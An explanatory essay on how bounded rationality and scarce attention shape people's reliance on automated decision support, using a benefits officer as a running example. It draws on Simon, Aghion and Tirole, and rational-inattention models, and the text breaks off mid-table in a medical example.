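# How bounded rationality and limits of attention shape reliance on automated decision support

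## Bounded rationality, attention and decision support

Bounded rationality means choosing sensibly within limits of information, time and mental capacity, rather than finding the best option. The idea comes from economics and the study of administration. It applies directly to a common arrangement in benefits agencies, hospitals and military headquarters, where software sorts cases, flags some of them or recommends an answer, and a person with too many cases and too little time decides. Whether that person checks, follows or ignores the software depends largely on how much attention they can spare.

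### Good enough instead of best

In 1955 the American social scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed a replacement for the "economic man" of textbook theory. Economic man knows his options and their possible outcomes, ranks all the outcomes on a single scale and calculates which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations when a choice is at all complex. He wanted a theory of how people choose with the information and computing power they actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the term "bounded rationality" to a text Simon published in 1957.

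Simon proposed that a boundedly rational person chooses by satisficing, which he described in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). The person forms an idea of how good an option ought to be, looks at options as they turn up, and stops at the first one that meets the standard. Simon's example, from 1955, is the sale of a house. A seller decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and she must accept or refuse each before she sees the next. She takes the first that reaches her price, so she never learns whether someone would have paid $25,000 a week later.

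Simon also worked out the best possible rule. The seller should refuse any offer below the amount she can expect from waiting and choosing well on every later day, which she can find by working backward from the last day. Suppose she is certain of $14,000 on the last day, and each earlier day brings one offer, with equal chances of $12,000, $16,000 and $20,000. On the day before the last, she should take anything above $14,000, so if the house is still unsold that morning, she can expect $16,667 on average. One day earlier, therefore, she should turn down $16,000 and hold out for $20,000. This calculation is easy only because the example specifies the probabilities. A real seller would need nearly complete information about future offers. Simon thought that a seller without it will not calculate probabilities, but will start with a high price, watch what offers come in and adjust until she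 gets one she can accept.

This approach can save a great deal of effort. Simon tried it on two chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations, while a player looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. Two positions give only a rough estimate, but the difference is so large that the imprecision hardly matters.

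One objection is that satisficing is ordinary optimisation once the cost of searching is included. The economist George Stigler took this view in 1961, using the example of a used-car buyer who keeps visiting dealers until another visit would cost as much as it is likely to save. Simon accepted the mathematics and had published an equivalent result himself, but he replied that this view makes the chooser's problem harder, because she must also estimate the costs and returns of searching. The same disagreement applies to automated advice. Rational inattention, a model in which a person chooses how much to learn by weighing better decisions against the attention required, is closer to Stigler's view. But a worker can weigh the benefit of checking a system's advice against the effort only if she has some idea of how often the system is wrong, and she may not.

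### What information uses up

The 1955 paper is mostly about calculation. Simon turned to attention in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). He gave the example of neighbours who had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit, which left the neighbourhood with many rabbits and too little lettuce. He argued that information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), a blog post, reprints the central passages.

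Readers therefore spend more time on information, in total, than the people who produce it. Simon suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them with the hours of reading included. The result alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel. Similarly, when a department circulates a weekly report, it writes the report once, but everyone on the list has to spend time reading it.

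Simon drew a design rule from this: a new computer or unit relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out. *Information and Attention*, a later commentary on the talk, quotes the two ways it can do so. It can receive and store material that others would otherwise have to receive, or turn that material into something that takes less time to absorb. Designers should therefore consider how much information a system will keep away from people before they consider what it will supply.

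Simon supported all this with anecdote and argument, not measurement, but it remains the basic case for decision support. Its main difficulty is that a system saves its user's attention by sparing her from looking at some information, so she cannot correct errors in it. Organisations faced the same difficulty before they had computers, when specialists and routines condensed information.

### Three different limits

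"Too much to deal with" can refer to a lack of information, attention or capacity to reason through what one knows, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A benefits officer deciding whether someone qualifies for housing support lacks information if the claimant's employer never sent the payslips. She lacks attention if the payslips are on page 40 of a file she has no time to open. If she has read every page but still can't work out how irregular earnings, a tenancy that began mid-month and a lodger's rent combine under the rules, she lacks the capacity to reason through what she knows.

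Simon's Nobel lecture lists ways in which people fall short of omniscience: they do not know all the options, they are uncertain about outside events, and they cannot calculate the consequences. The list covers missing information and limited capacity; Simon discussed attention separately in his 1971 talk. More recent research in economics has concentrated on mental processes. In *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics*, a draft review of that research, Benjamin Enke (2024) separates information processing from uncertainty about facts, because people struggle even when nothing is uncertain or hidden. He also distinguishes attending to the relevant considerations from combining them and making trade-offs between them.

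One of his examples is a choice between a 30% chance of $120 and an 85% chance of $40. Many people would hesitate, even though both options fit on one line and no fact is missing, because they have to weigh a larger prize against better odds. Few would hesitate between $8 and $10. Enke's review also collects evidence that people make more mistakes when they have more pieces of information to consider. They cope by ignoring some considerations or by approximating, and their approximations tend to respond too weakly to the facts. Doctors, for instance, order too many tests for low-risk patients and too few for high-risk patients.

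A data link to the tax office gives the benefits officer the missing payslips. It does not help her find the relevant information on page 40, and may make it harder to find by adding pages 41 to 60. A tool that moves the relevant page to the top helps direct her attention, but the rules remain as hard to apply as before. To apply them, she needs a tool that does the calculation.

### What a decision-support system does

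A decision-support system is software that filters, ranks, flags, summarises or recommends while a person formally keeps the decision. In the benefits agency it might do any of the following:

- filter, by removing duplicate claims before the officer sees them;
- rank, by putting the claims most likely to contain a mistake at the top of her list;
- alert, by flagging a claim whose stated income differs from tax records;
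- summarise, by reducing a 60-page file to half a page;
- recommend, by proposing payment or refusal.

Under full automation, the software's output takes effect without anyone deciding the case, whereas with decision support a person can still say no. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of military cadets and the general public, uses a definition in which the algorithm suggests solutions that a human expert can accept or reject. This definition fits recommendations best. A ranked list contains no proposal to reject, yet the claim at the bottom may never be properly examined. Similarly, a summary determines which facts the officer has in mind when she decides. Decision support can therefore steer an officer considerably even when she has the formal right to decide, and if she approves every recommendation within seconds, the process is close to full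 automation.

Suppose a benefits officer has 420 minutes a day for 60 claims, and a system recommends payment or refusal for each. She can accept a recommendation as it stands or spend time or effort checking it against other evidence. A full check takes 20 minutes, so fully checking all 60 claims would take 1,200 minutes. Suppose also that a full check finds, on average, 60% of the system's errors. Extra time would then help her only up to a point, because some errors concern facts that are not in the file and others concern rules that she also finds difficult.

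### Relying too much and too little

The vocabulary for what can go right and wrong at her desk is fairly settled, though writers differ at the edges.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Letting the system's output, or its silence, stand in for one's own examination of the case | She pays a claim because the system recommends payment, without opening the file |
| Automation bias, or over-reliance | Relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants | She keeps accepting recommendations on self-employed claimants after learning that the system often misjudges their income |
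| Algorithm aversion, or under-reliance | Rejecting a system's advice more than its accuracy warrants | After one embarrassing mistake she replaces all the system's rent calculations with her own, which are wrong more often |
| Error of commission | Acting on wrong advice from the system | The system wrongly recommends refusal, and she refuses |
| Error of omission | Failing to act because the system raised no alert | The system raises no alert about a forged payslip, and she pays |

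With 420 minutes for 60 claims, the officer has to rely on something, and relying on an accurate system is a sensible use of her day. Reliance becomes automation bias only when it exceeds some standard. Kahn and colleagues set that standard by the accuracy of the technology or the importance of the task, so a degree of trust that is fine for a routine address change may be too much for a decision that could leave a family without a home. They describe algorithm aversion more loosely, as people rejecting automated advice in favour of their own judgement, and add that this can happen even when people have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Without some comparison of reliability, every justified correction would count as aversion.

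Automation bias usually takes the form of errors of commission or omission, but a single error does not prove the bias. If the system is right 98 times in 100 and the officer reasonably accepts its advice on small claims, she will eventually act on a wrong recommendation. That is an error of commission, but accepting the advice may still have been her best policy. The same officer can also rely on the system too much in some areas and too little in others, by trusting it on incomes, where it is weak, and overruling it on rents, where it is strong. An average over all her claims could make her reliance look appropriate.

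Agencies often know the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that people reject or change. A low rate doesn't show whether people are rubber-stamping recommendations or the system is working well unless the agency also knows how accurate the system is. Suppose officers changed 50 of 1,000 recommendations, agreeing with the system 95% of the time. If 200 of the 1,000 were wrong, the officers accepted at least 150 wrong recommendations and relied on the system too much. If only 10 were wrong, at least 40 of the changes replaced good advice with bad.

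Even the system's overall accuracy may not show whether the officers overrode the right recommendations. If exactly 50 recommendations were wrong, the officers may have caught all of them, or they may have missed all 50 and overridden 50 correct ones. To tell these cases apart, an agency has to establish the right answer independently for a sample of claims, including some on which officer and system agreed.

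## How organisations ration attention and why they adopt decision support

Long before they had software, organisations coped with scarce attention by handling familiar cases in a standard way, investigating mainly when something went wrong, assigning each issue to particular people and sending only the hard cases to experts. A decision-support system takes over part of this work and usually replaces an older method that also gave most cases little attention. The fair comparison is therefore with that method rather than with an official who reads every file closely.

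### Routines and problem-driven search

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon explained how routines save attention. A familiar event sets off a set series of steps, so nobody has to work out what to do each time. When a change-of-address form reaches a benefits office, a clerk updates the record, checks whether the new rent alters the award and sends a letter. She needs to stop and think only if something about the form is unusual. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, trace the idea that organisations are a response to the limits of human attention back to the early work of the Carnegie school, the group of researchers that included March and Simon.

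A checklist is a written routine that spares people from keeping every step in mind. The OECD's *Applying Behavioural Science in the Italian Public Administration* cites six Dutch hospitals where mortality fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when staff used checklists. Hospitals differ greatly from benefits offices, though, and the OECD warns that the evidence for a particular practice in a particular setting can be weak.

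People also need a way to decide when a routine is no longer good enough. Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), argued that firms mostly search for something better when results fall short of a target. Firms look first near where the problem appeared and at options close to what they already do, and they stop once they find an acceptable fix. If appeals against housing decisions rise above the target, managers look at the housing team's procedures and leave the disability team alone because its figures look fine.

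Problem-driven search saves attention, but it depends on errors causing visible trouble. If a claimant wrongly loses her housing support and never appeals, the error doesn't show up in any figure that managers watch, so nobody looks for the cause.

### Who hears about what

Even a visible problem gets attention only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, argued that what a firm does depends on which issues and answers its decision-makers focus on. Their focus depends on their situation and on how the firm's rules, resources and relationships bring particular issues and people together. A manager may care a great deal about wrongful refusals and still do nothing about them, because the agenda for her monthly meeting covers late payments but not refusals.

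Ocasio, Laamanen and Vaara (2018) call such channels "pipes and prisms". A channel carries an issue to some people and not others, and affects how they see it. The same refusal might appear as a saving in a budget report and as hardship in a complaint. They consider this picture incomplete because people also win attention for an issue by speaking up and lobbying colleagues, but most claims have nobody to do this for them.

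Hierarchies save the attention of the people who know most. In *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, Garicano (2000) modelled an organisation in which it is hard to find the person who can solve a given problem. The most efficient arrangement is often for front-line workers to learn the common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialists. Suppose each clerk at an agency handles 20 claims a day and a specialist can answer 20 questions a day. If clerks can settle 90% of their claims, each refers two a day, and one specialist can serve ten clerks. If they learn enough to settle 95%, the same specialist can serve 20, but the agency must pay for every clerk's extra training.

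There is some evidence that the gains are large. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard used data on the earnings and organisation of American lawyers to estimate that working in hierarchies raises the industry's output by at least 30%. They fitted a model of this kind to the data rather than observing firms reorganise, so the estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

The arrangement also relies on clerks recognising which cases are beyond them. In Garicano's model, a worker who doesn't know the answer knows this and asks. A clerk who has confidently misunderstood a rule won't ask, so her mistakes never reach the specialist. Software can create the same problem if it displays recommendations for easy and hard cases in the same way.

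### Rationing at the front line

Much of the rationing happens where managers can't easily see it. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. They have considerable discretion and more work than they can do properly, so they cope by making people wait, telling them little about what they could claim, sorting them into rough categories and favouring those who seem likely to succeed. Lipsky concluded that these habits effectively become the policy that the public receives.

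The benefits officer with 60 claims and 420 minutes might approve familiar-looking claims at a glance, spend an hour on a family about to lose its home and leave the self-employed until Friday. She would be setting these priorities herself, without instructions from a manual. A colleague may set different ones, so a claimant's chance of a careful reading depends partly on which officer gets the claim.

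Her employer could tell her to examine every claim, but a full check takes 20 minutes, so:

420 ÷ 20 = 21 full checks, and 60 − 21 = 39 claims without one.

The 39 claims pass unexamined whatever the procedure requires. If the agency requires her to open and sign all 60, at a minute each, she has 360 minutes left, enough for only 18 full checks. If she divides her time equally, each claim gets seven minutes, about a third of what a full check needs.

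A full check catches 60% of the errors in the claims it covers. If she picked her 21 claims at random, she would check 35% of the claims and catch, on average, 21% of all errors. She could catch more by choosing the claims well, but deciding which ones to check is itself a problem, and 39 claims would still go unchecked.

This arithmetic explains much of the appeal of decision support. Van Rooy (2024), in *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, cites several authors who argue that decision support can make public bodies more efficient and improve their decisions. These arguments are largely about what the technology could do, but the mechanism is plausible. A ranking could direct the officer to the 21 claims that most need her attention. A good summary could cut a check from 20 minutes to 10, letting her complete 42. Managers may also prefer one rule they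 can inspect to each officer's private habits.

### What a ranking or summary leaves out

The ranking determines which claims the officer reviews, because she works down the list until her time runs out. A claim with a well-forged payslip looks ordinary, so it is ranked fiftieth. She never opens it, the agency pays, and the claimant has no reason to complain, so the agency's records show a correct payment. If developers later use those records to improve the ranking, they will train the system to treat similar claims as low risk.

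Mistakes in how the system ranks claims are harder for a reviewer to notice than mistaken recommendations, because they keep the evidence out of her sight. If the system wrongly recommends refusing a claim she is reading, she has both the recommendation and the evidence in front of her, and the claimant can appeal.

Van Rooy gives the spam filter as an example of software that acts unless a person vetoes it. In principle the user is in charge, but to veto the filter's decisions she has to look through the spam folder, which the filter was supposed to save her from doing.

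Summaries raise a similar problem. March and Simon observed that when people pass on their conclusions without the evidence, recipients have little means of judging whether those conclusions are right. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a recent example, in which researchers asked an AI model to choose the most relevant papers on a question and then review them. The review seemed competent at first, but finding its flaws took knowledge of the field, and correcting them meant reading the papers. This was a single exercise and the researchers judged the results themselves, but it suggests that such flaws would be hard to find for the people most likely to want a summary, who haven't read the originals.

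People can more easily see what a system has missed when others have done the same work independently. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey from the AAAI-26 conference, which tried out AI reviews of submitted papers. Of the authors and committee members who responded, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, but 49.4% thought the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. The survey recorded opinions and did not count missed points, but respondents could compare the AI reviews with human ones. An officer who sees only the half-page summary of a 60-page file has nothing to compare it with.

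Adding a second system may not help much if it resembles the first. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Counting only cases where reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper, the overlap was 20.9% between AI reviewers and 3.4% between humans. Systems that raise the same points don't necessarily miss the same points, but they probably often do. Officers with different habits at least miss different things. But 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct, so a system can also find things that people have overlooked.

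### Formal and real authority

An official can keep the right to make a decision while someone else effectively controls it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the first "formal authority" and the second "real authority", and built a model to explain how different people come to hold them.

In the model, a superior and a subordinate consider several projects, and each can put effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average because their interests may differ. *α* is above 0 and at most 1, and a higher *α* means their interests agree more closely.

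When the superior has learned nothing, she approves his proposal. This isn't laziness, because some of the alternatives would do serious harm and she can't tell which. Her expected payoff is:

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her effort.

Finding out for herself therefore gains her (1 − *eα*)*B*. Suppose *B* is 100, the subordinate is informed 90% of the time (*e* = 0.9) and *α* is 0.8. She can expect 72 without learning anything, so finding out gains her only 28. If *α* were 0.5, she could expect 45 and would gain 55 by finding out. She therefore has little reason to investigate when an able subordinate wants roughly what she does.

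Overload makes approval more common. As a superior takes on more subordinates, each extra bit of supervision becomes harder, so she learns less about each project and approves more that she would have rejected had she known more. Urgency also makes approval more common, because investigating delays the project's benefits. Aghion and Tirole give the example of external thesis examiners, who usually have to accept the thesis if they wait for the finished document before getting involved.

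The benefits officer is in much the same position as the superior. She has formal authority over all 60 claims, but the system has processed all the files. When she approves the 39 recommendations she hasn't checked, real authority over those claims lies with the system, and through it with the people who designed and configured it. Whether another check is worth her time depends on what she expects to find.

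The comparison fails in several places, however. One is that overload has a benefit in the model, because a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him less often works harder to find good projects. Aghion and Tirole conclude that an organisation should take on more subordinates than would be profitable if their effort stayed the same, because a superior with spare time could not credibly promise not to interfere. Software makes no extra effort when its user is busy, so the agency loses control over the 39 claims without gaining any initiative in return.

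A benefits system also has no career or private interest of its own, but its designer or vendor may. A vendor whose fee depends on the number of claims processed gains from quick approvals, and a finance department that sets the threshold for refusal may care more about savings than the benefits agency does. Aghion and Tirole also show that a subordinate whose aims differ enough from a superior's will withhold information that would help the superior investigate. A vendor could similarly have reason to keep error rates off the officer's screen. But a system can also make errors that benefit nobody. Changing the vendor's contract may help with a conflict of interest, whereas these errors call for better data or testing.

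More supervision could also affect a vendor in the opposite way to the subordinate in the model. Aghion and Tirole distinguish their case from embezzlement or tax evasion, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct and closer monitoring improves behaviour. A vendor tempted to skimp on testing is closer to an embezzler, because it has less to fear from selling a poor system if officers rarely check.

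Finally, the subordinate in the model would rather admit ignorance than guess, and his proposals are never worse for the superior than doing nothing. The benefits system, by contrast, recommends payment or refusal for every claim, even when it has little information, and a wrongful refusal can do great harm. The officer can therefore rely on the model's reassuring conclusion about approving proposals unexamined only if the system is accurate enough.

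### When output grows faster than review

Suppose the system works well enough that the agency raises the officer's load from 60 claims a day to 120. She can still fully check only 21, so the share she fully checks falls from 35% to 17.5%. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern at a software company over more than two years.

In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main code. He and colleagues collected 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured how each developer's output changed after the developer started using AI tools, and compared this with the change over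 the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
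|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra work therefore went to automated reviewers or was approved without comment. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically, which is no longer decision support. Changes that still got a written human comment were not finished any faster. The slowest tenth of them took at least about 63 hours from start to finish before the surge and at least about 73 hours in 2026.

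The evidence that AI raised output is stronger than the evidence about what happened to review. Developers chose when to start using the tools, but their output was flat beforehand and rose afterwards. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain, and one of their alternative methods gave an average effect that was not statistically significant. They could only describe trends in review across a single company, where many things were changing at once.

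Approval without comment is also an imperfect sign of inattention, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to say. AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, which suggests that reviewers were not approving them indiscriminately. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, though this measure misses undetected defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

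The company was unusually well suited to AI, with no limits on spending for the tools and many new projects, so He and colleagues treat their productivity estimates as an upper bound. A benefits agency might see a smaller rise in output, and its mistakes would be harder to undo. A software team can often reverse a bad change within days, but a family that wrongly loses its housing support may lose its home before anyone looks at the file.

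## When a busy person checks the machine's advice

An officer who approves a recommendation without reading it may be careless, or she may have judged correctly that checking it was not worth the effort. Economists have built several models of that judgement. Even in the simplest, a more accurate system can lead to more wrong decisions, because it gives people less reason to check.

### A check that is all or nothing

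Take a single claim, and suppose the benefits officer can either accept the system's recommendation or carry out a full check, with nothing in between. A check is worth her while if:

error rate × detection rate × loss > cost of the check.

Suppose a busy person finds 60% of a system's errors when she checks its recommendations. A wrong decision does 100 units of harm, and a check takes effort equivalent to 2.4 of those units. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, a check prevents 5% × 60% × 100 = 3 units of harm on average. That is more than the effort it takes, so she checks. If her agency then buys a system that is wrong 3% of the time, a check prevents only 1.8 units, so she stops.

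| Per claim | 95% accurate | 97% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from a check | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Does she check? | Yes | No |
| Wrong final decisions | 2% | 3% |
| Harm from wrong decisions | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Cost of checking | 2.4 | 0 |
| Total cost | 4.4 | 3.0 |

The new system is an improvement only if we count the effort spent on decisions. Decision quality, which is the expected value of the final decision before subtracting that effort, has fallen by 1 unit, but net value, which subtracts the effort, has risen by 1.4.

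Checking breaks even for her when the system's error rate is 4%. Just above that rate she checks, and about 1.6% of final decisions are wrong. Just below it she stops checking, and almost 4% are wrong. The system would have to be more than 98% accurate for her unchecked decisions to be better than the checked ones she made when it was 95% accurate. An agency that tested only the software would see steady improvement and miss the rise in wrong decisions.

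However, errors rise only if the officer used to have time to check. The officer with 60 claims a day can fully check only 35% of them. With the 95% system, 2% of her checked decisions and 5% of her unchecked ones are wrong, or 3.95% overall. With the 97% system and no checks, 3% are wrong. For her, the new system is better on both measures. In this example, errors rise only where people used to check more than two-thirds of their claims, so the danger is greatest in well-staffed offices that have been checking carefully.

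When her day is full, spending 20 minutes checking one claim also leaves her less time for others, and she misses any errors she would have found in that time. A claim worth checking on a quiet day may therefore not be worth checking on a busy Monday.

### Looking only as closely as it pays

Many checks can be more or less thorough. The officer can glance at a payslip, read the whole file or study every figure in it. In rational inattention models, she chooses how closely to look. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, trace this approach to a 2003 paper by the economist Christopher Sims and credit Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015) with the formula for the resulting choices.

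The models set the price of attention by how much uncertainty it removes. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which comes from the mathematics of communication. Entropy is zero when a person is certain and highest when every possibility seems equally likely. With two possibilities, it is 0.69 at even odds, 0.50 when she is 80% sure and 0.33 when she is 90% sure. The cost of looking is:

λ × the expected fall in entropy.

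λ (lambda) represents how burdensome attention is for her, and is high when she is rushed and low on a quiet afternoon. The burden of a look grows with how much she learns from it, starting from zero when she learns nothing.

In the choice formula, the chance that she takes an action in a given situation depends on how often she takes that action overall, multiplied by e<sup>reward/λ</sup>. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and she follows the advice in a share *p* of all cases. Then:

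- chance of following advice that is right = *p*e<sup>1/λ</sup> ÷ (*p*e<sup>1/λ</sup> + 1 − *p*);
- chance of following advice that is wrong = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)e<sup>1/λ</sup>).

When checking the advice takes a great deal of effort, e<sup>1/λ</sup> is close to 1 and the two chances are almost equal, so her decision hardly depends on whether the advice is right. When checking takes little effort, e<sup>1/λ</sup> is very large, and she follows nearly all the good advice and rejects nearly all the bad.

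At some point she stops looking altogether. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, show that with two equally important outcomes she follows the advice unread once it leaves her surer than:

e<sup>1/λ</sup> ÷ (1 + e<sup>1/λ</sup>).

That is 88% when λ is 0.5 and 73% when λ is 1.

Suppose the system's advice leaves her 80% sure of the right choice. If she is busy, with λ at 1, she doesn't check advice once she is more than 73% sure, so she follows every recommendation and 20% of her decisions are wrong.

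If she has more time, with λ at 0.5, she looks. The share of recommendations she follows is then:

*p* = 0.8 ÷ (1 − e<sup>−2</sup>) − 0.2 ÷ (e<sup>2</sup> − 1) ≈ 0.894.

Out of 1,000 recommendations, 200 are wrong. She overrides 106, of which 93 were wrong and 13 were right. She follows the other 107 wrong recommendations, which is 53% of the bad advice, even though she checks the machine sensibly.

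About 88% of her decisions are now right, compared with 80% if she had not looked. The improvement is worth 0.081, but the effort offsets 0.068 of that, leaving a net gain of only 0.013. She overrides the system nearly 11% of the time, while her busy colleague, using the same system, never does. A manager who compared the two rates might conclude that they disagree about the system, when they differ only in workload.

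Suppose the agency improves the system, so that its advice leaves her 85% sure. She spends less than half as much effort as before, and about 88% of her decisions are still right. Until the advice leaves her 88% sure, improving it saves her effort but doesn't make her decisions more accurate. Beyond that point she is already spending no effort, so any further improvement makes her decisions more accurate. Researchers who compared only final decisions in a trial could therefore conclude that a useful improvement had no effect.

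The stakes matter as much as her workload. Doubling the value of a correct decision has the same effect as halving λ, so someone who would follow advice on a small claim without checking when 73% sure would need to be 88% sure if the stakes doubled. Boyacı and colleagues also let one correct decision be worth more than the other. Suppose λ is 0.5, correctly refusing an ineligible claimant is worth 1 and correctly paying an eligible one is worth 2. Their formulas imply that the officer will pay without reading the file once she is 87% sure the claimant is eligible, but will refuse without reading it only if she is 98% sure the claimant is ineligible. She can therefore sensibly approve most payments at a glance and still read nearly every file in which the system recommends refusal.

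### Fewer errors overall, but more of one kind

Boyacı and colleagues used this framework to study a machine that answers part of a question and leaves the rest to a person. In their main model, a case is positive only if two pieces of evidence are both positive. The machine assesses the first perfectly and without any effort from the person, who has to assess the second herself.

Fraud checks can work like this. Say a claim is fraudulent only if the stated income differs from tax records and the claimant has no good explanation. Software can compare the records, while the officer has to judge the explanation. Suppose 20% of claims are fraudulent and the records match for 60%. Those 60% are certainly honest, and half of the remaining 40% are fraudulent. The model then gives these results for 1,000 claims:

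| Officer | Fraudulent claims paid | Honest claims refused | Cost of effort per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less busy (λ = 0.5), alone | 107 | 13 | 0.068 |
| Less busy, with the software | 24 | 24 | 0.066 |
| Busy (λ = 1), alone | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Busy, with the software | 54 | 54 | 0.044 |

Both officers make far fewer errors with the software. Boyacı and colleagues prove that overall accuracy never falls in their model. But both also refuse honest claimants more often, and the busy officer works harder than before.

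The busy officer's odd-looking results follow from what she did without the software. She was 80% sure that each claim was honest, which was above her 73% threshold, so she paid them all unread and refused no honest claimants. The software clears 600 claims and leaves 400 that are equally likely to be honest or fraudulent. Reading a claim is most worthwhile at even odds, so she starts reading these, catches most of the fraud and refuses some honest claimants by mistake. The less busy officer was already reading claims, so the software saves her about as much work as it creates.

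The model suggests that such software is most likely to increase effort in the busiest offices, where an agency might buy it to lighten the load. ESMT Berlin's *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human’s workload, too* (2023), a press release about the research, gives a medical example: when a disease is rare and doctors are short of time, a machine could lead to more misdiagnosed patients. Since overall accuracy cannot fall in the model, the additional misdiagnosed patients must be healthy people whom doctors diagnose as ill, and the number of sick people whom doctors miss must fall by at least as much.

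That may still be a poor exchange, because the accuracy result counts a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as equally bad. If refusing an honest claimant were three times as bad as paying a fraudulent one, the busy officer's errors would do 216 units of harm with the software and 200 without it. She would presumably behave differently if she weighed the errors that way, but she may weigh them equally even when the claimant or the agency does not.

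In the main model, the machine is never wrong about its part of the question. Boyacı and colleagues also consider a machine that makes mistakes at known rates. Its advice still never lowers overall accuracy, but it can make either kind of error more common, although not both at once.

### Yes-or-no questions are safer

Chen and colleagues asked more generally whether advice can reduce decision quality when people respond to it sensibly. In their model, a person receives advice, chooses how closely to look at the case and then acts. They prove that advice never lowers decision quality if the case can be in only two states, such as eligible and ineligible, however many options the person has and whatever the stakes. The result holds when the effort of looking is measured by the expected fall in entropy or in another suitable measure of uncertainty.

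The proof uses the fact that the officer's possible beliefs after the advice average out to her belief before it. For example, if she starts out 50% sure that a claimant is eligible, the advice might leave her either 80% or 20% sure, with equal probability. Decision quality with the advice is likewise the average of what she achieves from each new belief. Advice does harm only when this average is lower than what she would have achieved from her original belief.

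For the officer with λ at 0.5, decision quality is 88% whenever her belief lies between 12% and 88%, and it rises towards 100% as her belief approaches 0% or 100%. The graph looks like a valley with a flat floor. This curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. The average of the decision quality at two beliefs is therefore never lower than the quality at the average of those beliefs. Chen and colleagues show that the curve is always convex when there are two states.

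This seems to contradict the first example, in which a recommendation was simply right or wrong and a better system led to more errors. The results differ because the officer in that example could not scale down her check. With the 97% system she would have liked to look a little less, but she could only spend 2.4 units or nothing. Her attention therefore fell from full to zero at the break-even point, and decision quality dropped with it. When she can look as little as she likes, her effort shrinks gradually as the advice improves. By the time she stops, she is learning almost nothing from looking, so stopping does no harm.

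Giving her one intermediate option makes the drop smaller. Suppose she could take a five-minute look that cost 0.6 units and found 22% of errors. With the 95% system she would still choose the full check, which has a total cost of 4.4, compared with 4.5 for the short look. With the 97% system she would choose the short look, which has a total cost of 2.94, compared with 3.0 for doing nothing. Switching from the 95% system to the 97% system would then raise errors from 2% to 2.34%, instead of to 3%.

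Office work includes both kinds of check. An officer can read a file for two minutes or twenty, but she can't make part of a phone call to an employer, and a request for tax records may take a week whether she wants one figure or ten. Chen and colleagues' guarantee does not apply, even to yes-or-no decisions, when the evidence that exposes errors takes a fixed amount of time or effort to get.

### A doctor who stops testing

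With three states, advice can lower decision quality even when the person can choose how closely to look. In Chen and colleagues' example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients of three kinds. Treatment is worth 3 to a severely ill patient, 1 to a low-risk patient and −3 to a patient in a third group, whom it harms. No treatment is worth 0. Of every 1,000 patients, 100 are severely ill, 300 are low-risk and 600 would be harmed. The doctor can't tell them apart without tests, which take attention, and λ is 1.

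Treating everyone would do more harm than good, so without AI she tests. Her tests are imperfect because she economises on them, but they are good enough to make treatment worthwhile. Decision quality is 0.364 per patient, and subtracting the 0.244 cost of the tests leaves a net value of 0.120.

Now she gets an AI system that identifies every severely ill patient and never raises a false alarm. She treats everyone it flags. Among the rest, one in three would benefit slightly from treatment and two in three would be harmed by it. Finding those who would benefit takes careful testing for a small gain, so she stops testing and treats none of the unflagged patients.

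| Group | Treated without AI | Treated with AI | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill (100) | 86 | 100 | +43 |
| Low-risk (300) | 133 | 0 | −133 |
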